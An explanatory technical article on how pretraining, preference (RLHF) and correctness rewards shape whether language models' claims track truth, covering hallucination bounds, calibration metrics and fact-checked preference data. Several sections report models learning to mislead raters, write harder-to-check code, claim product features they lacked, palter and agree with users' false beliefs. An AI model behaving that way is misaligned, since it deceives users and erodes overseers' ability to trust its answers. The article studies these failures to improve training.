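# Training language models to track truth: preference rewards, proper scoring rules and peer prediction

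## What it means for a reward to depend on truth

A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT write their answers by drawing tokens from those probabilities, one at a time. The answers are usually fluent but sometimes false. Developers shape them through training, in which an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to score better on a numerical objective the developers choose. The objective therefore largely determines whether the trained model's assertions (the statements it presents as true) depend on the facts.

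### From text to reward

Language models are trained in stages, and most companies publish little about theirs. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, is an exception, with data and recipes released for every stage of a family of open models. The first and by far the largest stage, pretraining, uses up to 5.9 trillion tokens, mostly crawled text, plus a large collection of academic PDFs. The next stage uses another 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen code, mathematics and general knowledge, and a shorter stage then trains the models on long documents.

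In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token, and each prediction is graded only against the token that appears in the document. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that no statement is labeled true or false. A model at this stage continues text and does not reliably answer questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) shows the pretrained model Llama 3.1 405B Base responding to an unfinished sentence about who was US president in 2006. It supplied George W. Bush, then continued with text about senators, executive orders and the calendar for 2009.

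Supervised fine-tuning teaches the pretrained model to answer questions. Developers collect example questions with good answers and train the model to predict the answers token by token, with the same loss as in pretraining. The model's predictions are still scored against a piece of text, but now someone has selected that text as an example of a good answer.

In the next stage, training by reward, the model writes whole answers, a grader gives each one a number, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators see two answers to the same prompt and choose between them. A separate reward model learns to predict their choices and scores new answers in their place. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program compares the answer with a known solution. Lambert gives the example of summing the primes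 below 20, where the program extracts the final number from the response and gives a reward of 1 if it is 77. For code, the check is usually a set of tests that the code must pass.

*Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) compares the RLHF and RLVR objectives in symbols. RLHF maximises the expected value of a learned function $r(y,x)$, where $x$ is the prompt and $y$ the response. RLVR replaces that function with $\mathbb{1}\{y=y^*\}$, which is 1 when the response matches the correct answer $y^*$ and 0 otherwise. Developers commonly use both kinds of signal. For example, the Olmo 3 reasoning model went through supervised fine-tuning, then training on preference pairs, then reinforcement learning on a mixture of checkable and uncheckable tasks.

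### Changing the fact and keeping the words

A reward depends on truth if changing the fact, while the model's answer stays the same, changes the expected reward. Suppose a user asks when the public library in a small town opened, and the model replies, "It opened in 1931." If the expected reward for that reply is the same whether the library opened in 1931 or 1934, training on that reward cannot teach the model to get this date right, though it may teach other things.

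A correctness reward depends on truth if $y^*$ comes from the library's records or some other ground truth independent of the model. If the answer key has the wrong year, the reward goes to answers that give that year.

It is harder to say whether a preference reward depends on truth. The function $r(y,x)$ does not take the state of the world as an input, so once developers have fixed the reward model, "It opened in 1931" gets the same reward whether or not it is true. Truth can affect the reward earlier, when annotators choose between answers. An annotator who looks up the date will favour the right answer, and the reward model may learn some of that preference. Annotators who don't check can respond only to plausibility, meaning how likely the answer is to pass as true with someone who has not checked. Even careful choices give limited information about truth because, as Lambert notes,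 the chosen answer is often incorrect and only better than the alternative.

In next-token prediction, the reward also depends only partly on truth. For any one document, the target is whatever the author wrote, so a model that reproduces the author's mistake gets full credit. Across the whole corpus, the reward does depend on the facts, because people would have written different things if the facts had been different. This is how pretrained models come to know anything. But the dependence comes entirely through the text, so it is weak or absent when only one person, or nobody, wrote down a fact such as a date.

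### Being right, being honest and being believed

People who want "truthful" models may want different things. *Truthful AI* (2021) calls a system truthful if it makes only, or almost only, true statements, honest if it states only what it believes, and undeluded if its beliefs are true. An honest system can still mislead people if its beliefs are false. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) likewise separates honesty from accuracy, scoring honesty by comparing a model's statement with its belief and accuracy by comparing that belief with the ground truth.

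The difference between true and honest answers matters for training because developers can often check answers but can rarely check beliefs. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes the natural proposal of rewarding true answers and hoping that honest agents result. However, an agent can always be honest, even when it knows too little to be right. The paper proves that in suitable environments, if an agent is in a position to guess the answer correctly, its honest answers are the true ones above some level of capability. Below that level, or when the evidence is not available to the agent, its honest answers can be false.

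It is also unclear what a language model's beliefs are. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), researchers can sometimes work out from a model's internals what it assesses to be true, and where they cannot, honesty has no operational definition. Stated probabilities can be partly checked without settling what the model believes. If a model writes "30% sure" beside many answers, anyone with an answer key can see whether about 30% of them are right. A persistent mismatch shows that something is wrong with the reports, though a match does not prove that the model reported its own probability.

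*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) gives direct evidence that training can make a model more convincing and less accurate at the same time. The study examined more than 466,000 checkable claims that 17 models made in about 91,000 persuasive conversations. The most persuasive models and prompting strategies tended to produce the least accurate information. The post-training methods that raised persuasiveness also lowered accuracy, though in some cases by only a couple of percentage points. The models were trying to change people's minds about politics, so the size of the effect may differ for ordinary questions.

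### Why pretraining does not settle the matter

One might expect a model that predicts text extremely well to know what is true and to say so. The pretraining objective is the log loss,

$$L(\hat p)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\left[-\log \hat p(x)\right],$$

where $p$ is the distribution the training text comes from and $\hat p$ is the model. The loss is lowest when $\hat p=p$. In the language of scoring rules it is a proper score, one on which a forecaster does best by reporting its real probabilities, but the event it scores is the next token of a text. If 70% of the relevant documents date the library to 1931 and 30% to 1934, the best prediction is 70/30, whichever year is correct.

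Cleaning up the documents would not be enough. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, assume training text with no errors in it at all and show that pretraining still pushes a model towards producing false statements. Their argument links the generation of text to a classification problem. Divide all plausible statements into a valid set $\mathcal{V}$ and an error set $\mathcal{E}$. Now build a quiz in which half the items are valid statements from the training distribution and half are random errors, and use the language model to take it: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. If $\mathrm{err}_{iiv}$ is the share of quiz items the model misclassifies ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), and $\mathrm{err}$ is the probability that the model generates an error, then

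$$\mathrm{err}\ \ge\ 2\,\mathrm{err}_{iiv}-\frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|}-\delta .$$

Here $\delta$ is the gap between the total probability that the model and the training distribution give to the statements above the threshold.

The factor of 2 comes from two kinds of mistake. The first is accepting a false statement. Each false statement the model accepts appears in the quiz with probability $1/(2|\mathcal{E}|)$, but the model generates it with probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, more than twice as often. The second is rejecting a true statement. When $\delta$ is near zero, the model must put about as much total probability on statements below the threshold as the training text does. Valid statements below the threshold can account for at most $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ of that probability, since each has at most $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, so the rest must be on errors.

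Some facts are hopeless for any classifier. Spelling follows patterns; birthdays do not, and a model that has never seen a person's birthday cannot work it out. For facts of this sort Kalai and colleagues derive a bound from the singleton rate $sr$, the share of the $N$ training examples that answer a question answered nowhere else in the data. With probability at least 99%,

$$\mathrm{err}\ \ge\ sr-\frac{2}{\min_c|\mathcal{E}_c|}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}-\delta ,$$

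where $|\mathcal{E}_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to question $c$. The reason singletons matter goes back to an estimator of Alan Turing's: the share of items seen exactly once in a sample is a good estimate of how much probability belongs to items not yet seen. A model that answers unseen questions as often as the training text would have answered them gets nearly all of them wrong. Hence the authors' illustration, that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a pretrained model should be wrong on at least 20% of birthdays.

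That figure ignores the correction terms. With 364 wrong dates for each person, the second term is about half a percentage point, but the third shrinks slowly as the number of training examples grows. With $\delta=0$, the guaranteed minimum error rate is about 8% for a million training examples and about 18% for a hundred million.

The theorem also assumes that the correct answers are random and independent, that each fact has a single written form, and that training and test questions come from the same distribution. The authors expect real data, with its errors and its many ways of stating a fact, to lead to more errors. A model can avoid errors by violating the assumption about $\delta$. If it replies "I don't know" to everything, it makes no errors but has a large $\delta$. Log loss discourages this, because whenever $\delta$ is not zero, scaling the probabilities above the threshold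 up or down would reduce the loss. Later stages of training do not discourage it in the same way, so the bound describes pretrained models and does not make false answers inevitable.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested an earlier version of the bound. They trained very simple models, which predict each token from the one before it, on 10,000 film facts at a time, and varied the share of facts that appeared only once. As that share rose from 0 to 100%, the rate of false generations rose from roughly 0 to 50%. Miscalibration also rose. The bound subtracts miscalibration, so a slope of about one half does not contradict it. They also deliberately miscalibrated models by repeating as little as 5% of the training examples, which cut false statements by up to 40%.

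### Measuring confidence against the facts

In those theorems, calibration concerns how often a model generates a text. The more common meaning, which is the one that matters for rewards, concerns how often an answer is right. A model is calibrated in this sense if 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right, and likewise at every other confidence level. Similarly, it should rain on about 30% of the days when a weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain. Matching the average forecast to the overall frequency of rain is a much weaker requirement.

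Researchers report three main numbers.

- **Expected calibration error (ECE).** Group the answers by stated confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each group by its size. Zero is perfect. The result can depend on how one draws the groups.
- **Brier score.** Average the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better.
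- **AUROC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Pick one right answer and one wrong answer at random; AUROC is the probability that the right one carries the higher confidence, counting a tie as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than a coin.

Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets five right. It states a confidence of 0.8 for five answers, of which four are right, and 0.2 for the other five, of which one is right. In each group, the stated confidence equals the fraction of answers that are right, so the ECE is 0. Each group contributes four squared errors of 0.04 and one of 0.64, so the Brier score is 1.6/10, or 0.16. There are 25 ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one. The right answer has the higher confidence in 16 pairs and ties in 8. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is (16 + 4)/25 = 0.80.

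The same ten answers with other confidences come out like this:

| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 on the stronger five, 0.2 on the weaker five | 0 | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 on the stronger five, 0.5 on the weaker five | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 on all ten | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The model in the last row gives its average accuracy as its confidence in every answer. This makes it perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which answers to trust. The overconfident model in the middle row is more useful, despite its far worse ECE. The model in the last row would also become miscalibrated on a harder set of questions.

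Calibration error can mislead in other ways. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that is always wrong and states 0% confidence every time has no calibration error, while a model that is always right and states 0% confidence every time has the highest possible calibration error.

### A question with a 0.3 chance

In the library example, suppose the model gives its best answer, 1931, a 0.3 probability of being right and spreads the remaining 0.7 over other years, each less likely than 1931. Suppose too that the 0.3 is well calibrated, so that among a thousand questions of this kind the best answer is right about 300 times.

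The model can assert "It opened in 1931", hedge with "Possibly 1931, but I'm only about 30% sure", or abstain by saying that it doesn't know. The bare assertion is false seven times in ten and hides the model's doubt. The hedge gives the user both the model's probability and a year to start from, while a vaguer hedge, such as "I think it was 1931", leaves the user to guess the probability. Abstaining avoids the falsehood but gives the user no year to check.

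A grader who has not checked the date sees the same confident sentence in the 300 cases where it is true and the 700 where it is false. A correctness reward differs between those cases, so it does change when the fact changes. But it averages 0.3 for asserting the date and 0 for "I don't know", so the model does better by guessing unless the reward includes a large enough penalty for errors.

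## Rewards learned from preferences

Preference training turns graders' choices between answers into a reward. How often the graders notice mistakes determines how strongly that reward depends on the truth.

### From choices to a trained model

Suppose an annotator prefers answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ for a prompt $x$. Developers usually describe such choices with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. Every answer has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and its chance of winning depends only on the difference between the two scores:

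$$p(y_w \succ y_l)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}} .$$

If annotators choose one answer over another 80% of the time, its score is higher by $\ln(0.8/0.2)$, or about 1.39. Nobody observes the scores, so developers train a reward model to estimate them. This is usually a language model with a new last layer that outputs a single number. Training minimises

$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

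over the collected pairs.

Only the differences between scores for answers to the same question matter, so adding ten points to all of those scores changes nothing. If "I don't know" never appears in the training pairs, the reward model has to extrapolate a score for it from other comparisons.

Developers then train the language model, called the policy at this stage, to write answers that score well. Taken too far, this produces answers that exploit quirks of the reward model. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, describe the usual remedy, a penalty for drifting from the starting policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

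$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

The coefficient $\beta$ sets the price of drift. The best policy has a simple form,

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, substitute $\pi^*$ into the objective, which becomes $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two distributions are, and it is zero only when they are identical. So the objective is highest at $\pi=\pi^*$.

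Combining this with the Bradley-Terry formula shows what happens to any two answers $a$ and $b$:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a\mid x)}{\pi^*(b\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b\mid x)}\left(\frac{p(a\succ b)}{p(b\succ a)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

With a small $\beta$, a mild preference among annotators becomes a strong tendency in the model. Developers can approximate $\pi^*$ with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. They can also skip the reward model by using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which rearranges the formula for $\pi^*$ to give the reward as $r=\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a constant. The constant cancels in the Bradley-Terry loss, so developers can train the policy directly on the pairs.

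### How many errors raters have to notice

Suppose raters compare "It opened in 1931" with "Possibly 1931, but I'm only about 30% sure." The following rates are invented. When a rater notices no error, the confident answer wins 80% of the time. When a rater notices that the date is wrong, it wins 10% of the time. Let $d$ be the detection rate, the share of wrong dates that raters notice, and suppose that they never mistake a right date for a wrong one. The date is wrong with probability 0.7, so the confident answer wins with probability

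$$0.8\,(1-0.7d)+0.1\,(0.7d)=0.8-0.49d .$$

This drops below one half when raters catch more than about 61% of errors ($d>0.3/0.49$). If they catch a smaller share, training favours the bare assertion even though it is false 70% of the time.

If the model is right with probability $q$ instead of 0.3, the confident answer wins with probability $0.8-0.7(1-q)d$. This depends on the truth only through $(1-q)d$, the share of comparisons in which a rater notices an error. If raters never notice errors ($d=0$), the confident answer wins 80% of the time, however often the model is right.

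Perfect detection does not fully solve the problem. At $d=1$, hedging beats a confident answer only when $q$ is below 4/7, about 0.57. That threshold depends on how much the raters like confident answers, and it would be lower if they liked them more.

Training then amplifies this preference for confident answers. At a detection rate of 20%, the confident answer wins about 70% of comparisons, or odds of 2.36 to 1. With $\beta=0.1$, the optimal policy raises those odds to the tenth power, which is more than 5,000 to 1. A model that began by hedging half the time would end up hedging about once in 5,000 answers.

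The calculation assumes that the reward model cannot distinguish right dates from wrong ones. A reward model built from a pretrained language model may have learned some dates from text, and it can give lower scores to answers that conflict with them. This helps more with famous libraries than with obscure ones.

### What reward models respond to

*A Long Way To Go* (2023) found that reward models' scores correlated strongly with answer length and that PPO consistently made answers longer.

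*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested how stated confidence affects the scores that reward models give. The study used answers from RewardBench, a collection of preferred and rejected responses. It gave reward models two copies of the same answer, one with a random confidence score between 7 and 10 and the other with a random score between 0 and 3. The models consistently scored the more confident copy higher, even when the benchmark marked the answer as rejected.

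Leng and colleagues tried two corrections, neither of which needs an answer key. One fine-tunes the reward model to prefer high confidence on preferred answers and low confidence on rejected ones. The other leaves the reward model alone and changes the reward to

$$\hat r+2(\hat r-\Delta)(s-0.5),$$

where $\hat r$ is the score of the answer with its confidence removed, $\Delta$ is a running average of past scores and $s$ is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. Both corrections lowered calibration error in most of their tests. (Ordinary PPO had raised it on some datasets and lowered it on others.)

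Both corrections treat the preferred answer as the correct one, so they inherit any errors the raters missed. Another problem is that the formula is linear in $s$, so the best confidence to report is 1 for an answer expected to score above average and 0 for one expected to score below, never an intermediate value such as 0.3.

Lower calibration error did not always make the confidence more informative, either. When Mistral-7B answered science questions directly, the first correction cut its ECE from 0.097 to 0.011, but its AUROC fell from 0.55 to 0.51. Its confidence then matched its accuracy on average but barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

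### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is the tendency to go along with a user's view even when it is false. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when preference training makes it worse. Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief. Let $p_1$ be the share of the starting policy's answers that agree with the user and $p_0$ the share that do not. Under the optimal policy, the rate of agreement changes by

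$$\frac{p_1p_0\,(m_1-m_0)}{Z(x)},$$

where $m_1$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the agreeing answers and $m_0$ is the average over the others. Agreement increases exactly when $m_1>m_0$. If the starting model almost always corrects the user, $p_1p_0$ is close to zero and training with a moderate reward changes little.

When the training pressure is weak, one can compare average rewards instead. If the Bradley-Terry formula fits the raters' choices, whether training increases or reduces sycophancy depends on their average log-odds of choosing an agreeing answer over a correcting one. A few corrections that raters strongly prefer can therefore outweigh many mild preferences for agreement. Suppose raters prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine out of ten pairs, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where the correction is excellent. Agreement wins 54% of all comparisons, but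 the average log-odds are about −0.09, so weak training would reduce sycophancy.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement by adding a user's mistaken belief to factual questions. For each question, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the endorsing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The researchers then sampled several answers per prompt from a model and kept the one with the highest reward. As they sampled more answers, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others.

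So the same reward models discouraged sycophancy on most prompts. The 30–40% figure also comes from answers written under specific instructions, and half of them were written under instructions to agree. A model without those instructions would produce a different mix of answers.

Shapira and colleagues derive a correction that subtracts a penalty for agreement, but only on prompts where the user is wrong. Developers therefore need some ground truth to identify those prompts. Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt rates the answers, since that person may share the mistake.

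### Convincing raters

Wen, Zhong and colleagues ran the best-known experiment on persuasion, reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They trained 7-billion-parameter models on two tasks with known answers. One task was to choose between two answers to a question about a long story and argue for the choice, and the other was to write a program. For the story task, they used two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of such arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For the programming task, the reward was 1 if the code passed the two simplest tests and 0 otherwise.

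People then judged the answers against the clock. Thirty-five freelancers had three minutes for each story question, and ten students had ten minutes for each program and could run it on tests of their own. After training, they approved of the answers more often, by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely improved. Wen and colleagues also reported how often raters accepted wrong answers. Subtracting those figures from 100% gives the detection rate, counting an unsure rater as having caught the error:

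| Task and reward | Errors caught before training | Errors caught after |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward from judged arguments | 59% | 35% |
| Story questions, reward from Chatbot Arena | 53% | 30% |
| Programs, reward from two simple tests | 70% | 52% |

The library calculation treated $d$ as fixed, but in this experiment $d$ fell by 18 to 24 points because the model learned to write answers whose errors were harder to find. Some arguments included invented statistics. The programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, and wrong ones could pass every test a rater wrote. When the researchers trained on actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people much less often.

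The experiment had serious flaws. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected its code and found that the reward models for the story task never received the story, and the policy received only the beginning. GPT-4o judged that 86–88% of the shortened stories lacked the information needed to answer the question. When the researchers reran the original setup, the model ended up answering nearly every question with the same letter.

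Chandna and colleagues then repeated the Chatbot Arena version with a newer model that reasoned before answering, and gave both it and the reward model the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they used the new model without the full story, accuracy stayed close to chance. They did not repeat the human study or the version with judged arguments. In the programming task, they found that roughly a third of the prompts had also been cut short, and a tight limit on output length may have encouraged dense, unreadable code.

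The original result is therefore weak evidence about ordinary RLHF, where the grader usually has the relevant material, and better evidence about training against a grader that cannot check. In the rerun, preference training raised accuracy when the grader and the model had the story, but hardly raised it when they did not.

### Indifference to what the model knows

In some tasks, the grader cannot see the evidence needed to judge an answer. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied a simulated shop in which the customer can see only prices and the assistant has a table of product features. For the cheapest product, the study varied what the table showed about the feature the customer wanted. It compared Llama-3-8b, a small open model, before and after RLHF aimed at the customer's immediate satisfaction.

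| What the assistant's table showed | Claimed the product had the feature, before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| It has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| It lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

After training, more than 80% of responses received the top satisfaction rating. The customer rated each response before having any chance to discover the error, so the detection rate was close to zero by design.

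Liang and colleagues also tested whether the model had lost track of the facts or had only stopped reporting them. They asked it multiple-choice questions and treated the probability it gave to the first token of an answer as its belief. Their "Bullshit Index" is 1 minus the absolute correlation between these beliefs and the model's claims. The index is near 1 when claims are unrelated to beliefs, and near 0 when the model always claims what it believes or always claims the opposite, since in both cases its claims depend on its beliefs. The index rose by 0.285 after RLHF. The researchers attribute this mainly to a change in the claims, because the beliefs had not become correspondingly confused. This interpretation assumes that first-token probabilities fairly measure belief.

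The effect was much smaller on a set of 2,400 scenarios in which assistants give advice. Four kinds of misleading language became about 8–10% more frequent there, compared with 27–58% in the shop. One of the four was paltering, which means using true statements to mislead, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. A rater who checked each sentence for accuracy would miss it. In the shop, the estimated harm that paltering did to customers' decisions nearly doubled after RLHF.

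### Putting checks into the pairs

Preference training may still work with better raters. If a rater looks up every library date, $d=1$ and the rater prefers the hedge in 69% of the comparisons. The readers who set the answer key for the story task had no time limit, and developers treat their combined judgement as the truth. Tools also help, but the students in the programming study could run code and still accepted about 30% of the wrong programs, even before any model was trained against such raters.

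Cost is the obstacle to having people fact-check the answers in preference data. Tian and colleagues cite an estimate that professional fact-checkers need about nine minutes to check one short biography written by a model, and that checking 505 biographies cost about $2,000. At that price, checking both answers in each of 80,000 pairs would cost more than $600,000.

"Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality" automated the fact-checking. It sampled several answers to each prompt from the model, used GPT-3.5 to split each answer into separate claims, and used another model to check the claims against Wikipedia. In each pair of answers, the one with the larger share of supported claims was preferred, and the model was trained on these preferences with DPO. After this training, 89.5% of Llama-2-7b's claims were correct in biographies of people not used in fine-tuning, compared with 74.8% for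 Llama-2-Chat, a version of the same model trained with ordinary RLHF. On medical questions, 78.3% were correct, compared with 63.6%. The error rate was therefore 58% lower on biographies and 40% lower on medical questions.

Llama-2-Chat is a general assistant, while the new model was trained on biographies and medical questions, so part of the gap may come from specialisation. A better comparison is Llama-2-Chat before and after the same training, which raised its accuracy from 74.8% to 83.1% on biographies and from 63.6% to 68.2% on medicine. Human checkers confirmed a large gain in a separate test of the method on an older model, so the model had not merely learned to exploit the automatic checker's errors.

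*FLAME* (2024) sampled ten biographies of each person and compared all 45 possible pairs by their factual scores. But the preferred response in a pair can still contain false sentences, and DPO makes those more likely along with the true ones. *Mask-DPO* (2025) labels individual sentences so that the model learns only from the correct sentences in the preferred response and the incorrect sentences in the rejected one.

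The gains may not carry over to other subjects. *Beyond Under-Alignment* (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on fact-checked biographies using several preference algorithms. Nearly all of them made biographies more accurate, but nearly all did poorly on other material, including open-ended questions and questions with false premises.

Fact-checked pairs favour true claims, but they do not necessarily teach a model to signal doubt. *LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) built pairs for that purpose. A "speaker" model answered 10,000 trivia questions ten times each, and a "listener" model decided whether to accept each answer based on how it sounded. The listener tended to rely on its own knowledge, so the researchers deleted the answer from the text. They then ranked the responses by comparing the listener's decisions with an answer key. Right answers that the listener accepted and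 wrong answers that it rejected tied for first, followed by right answers that it rejected and then wrong answers that it accepted.

In the library example, suppose two responses both name 1931, but one is confident enough for the listener to accept and the other is hedged enough for the listener to reject. The confident response wins only if the date is right, so the hedged one wins 70% of the time. In general, the hedged response wins more often whenever the chance of being right is below 0.5. The raters' preference for confidence no longer affects the result, because the answer key reveals every error.

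Stengel-Eskin and colleagues tested the trained model with five human annotators, leaving out questions whose answers the annotators already knew. The number of wrong answers they accepted fell from 32 to 17, while the number of right answers fell only from 31 to 30. The test was small, with just under 80 answers from each model. The trained model also said "I don't know" much more often, although its training data contained no abstentions.

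Most of the improvement in these studies comes from the truth signal used to rank the pairs. Pairs that reflect raters' preference for confidence teach a model to sound confident just as effectively. How developers use the truth signal also matters. In the LACIE study, training on pairs ranked only by correctness raised scores on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, from 0.27 to 0.39. Adding the listener raised them to 0.55 but made answers somewhat less informative. Tian and colleagues also used their Wikipedia labels for a different method, which adjusts a model's internal activations as it writes. Accuracy on Llama-2 biographies was 76.0% with that method and 89.5% with DPO.

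The signal can also come from a model's own answers, without an outside record. In another version, Tian and colleagues turned each claim into a question, had a model answer it 20 times and scored the claim by the share of answers in the largest matching group. Training on pairs built from these scores raised the accuracy of Llama-2's biographies to 84.6%. The method works to the extent that models answer more consistently when they are right, and it rewards a mistake that the model makes every time.

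### Models as judges

Many developers now use a language model in place of human raters. The same calculation applies, with $d$ as the share of errors that the judge detects. A judge with the right evidence can do well. When Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full stories, it answered 92–95% of the questions correctly. A reward model that received only the question, the options and the argument could not check the answer against the story. The Wikipedia checker in Tian's study is also a model judge, and it works because it is given the relevant article.

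Without such evidence, a judge can rely only on what it learned in training. If it learned the same wrong opening date as the policy, perhaps from the same web page, it will miss the errors that the policy makes most consistently. Adding judges trained on similar text would help little, for the same reason. Developers can instead give the judge documents to consult, or have a second model argue against the answer, as in debate. A judge that can only compare the answer with other models' answers measures agreement, which is also the starting point of peer prediction.

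## Rewards for correct answers and penalties for wrong ones

Developers who have an answer key can replace the raters with a correctness reward, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. This reward depends on truth, but it also encourages guessing.

### Why guessing pays

In the library example, naming 1931 earns 0.3 on average and "I don't know" earns 0. Guessing would still be better if the best answer had only a 1% chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best response under any grader that gives only 1 or 0 and always gives 0 for abstaining, because some answer must have a positive chance of earning 1, whatever the model believes.

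Stating doubt also doesn't change the reward. If the grader checks only the date, "Possibly 1931, but I'm only about 30% sure" gets the same reward as "1931" alone.

Scoring by accuracy can therefore favour a model that makes many more errors. Kalai and colleagues compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. Accuracy alone would rank o4-mini first, although it made almost four times as many errors.

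### Setting a price for errors

The usual remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers. Choose a threshold $t$ between 0 and 1, and give 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and $-t/(1-t)$ for a wrong answer. If the model's answer is right with probability $q$, answering earns on average

$$q-(1-q)\,\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{q-t}{1-t}.$$

This is positive exactly when $q>t$, so answering pays only when the chance of being right exceeds the threshold.

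| Threshold $t$ | Points lost for an error | Average score for answering, $q=0.3$ | Average score for answering, $q=0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −6.0 | −1.0 |

At all three thresholds, the model should decline to name the library's opening year. It should answer only if the penalty for an error is less than 3/7 of a point, which corresponds to a threshold below 0.3.

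The idea is much older than language models. Kalai and colleagues credit it to C. K. Chow, who in 1970 analysed the trade-off between a recognition system's errors and the cases it rejects as too uncertain. They also describe an equivalent rule that may be easier to explain, in which a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores 0 and abstaining scores $t$. If $t$ is 0.75, guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the guess is more than 75% likely to be right.

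The right threshold depends on what an error would cost. A wrong load limit for a lift can do more damage than a wrong expansion of an acronym. A single threshold also tells the user little about the model's confidence. At $t=0.75$ the model should abstain whether its best answer has a 0.3 or a 0.7 chance of being right. (Averaging the rule over many thresholds yields a scoring rule for stated probabilities, which can distinguish those cases.)

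### Telling the model the price

The model cannot choose the right threshold unless it is told the penalty. Kalai and colleagues propose "open rubrics", which put the scoring rule in the prompt beside the question. They tested this on the SimpleQA questions with four frontier models from late 2025.

They wanted to know whether each way of scoring would encourage a developer to adopt a simple method for reducing errors. In this method, the model answers a question twice and then judges whether the two answers agree. If they agree, it gives the first answer, and otherwise it abstains. When the prompt said nothing about scoring, the check reduced errors in all four models but also lowered their accuracy. With an open rubric that stated no penalty for errors, the check slightly raised accuracy:

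| Model | Accuracy, scoring not stated | With the check | Accuracy, open rubric with no penalty | With the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.47 |

The last column used a different check. Abstaining is pointless when errors carry no penalty, so the researchers had the model choose the better of its two answers instead. The small gains in that column come from a second attempt at the question, so they do not show that abstaining improves accuracy. When the open rubric set a penalty of 1, the original check raised the scores of all four models, with Gemini 3 Pro rising from 0.46 to 0.55.

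Open rubrics also separate how many questions a model can answer correctly from how often it guesses. When prompted to make its best guess, GPT-5-mini declined 1.5% of questions, down from 63.2%, and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, ahead of o4-mini's 20.2%.

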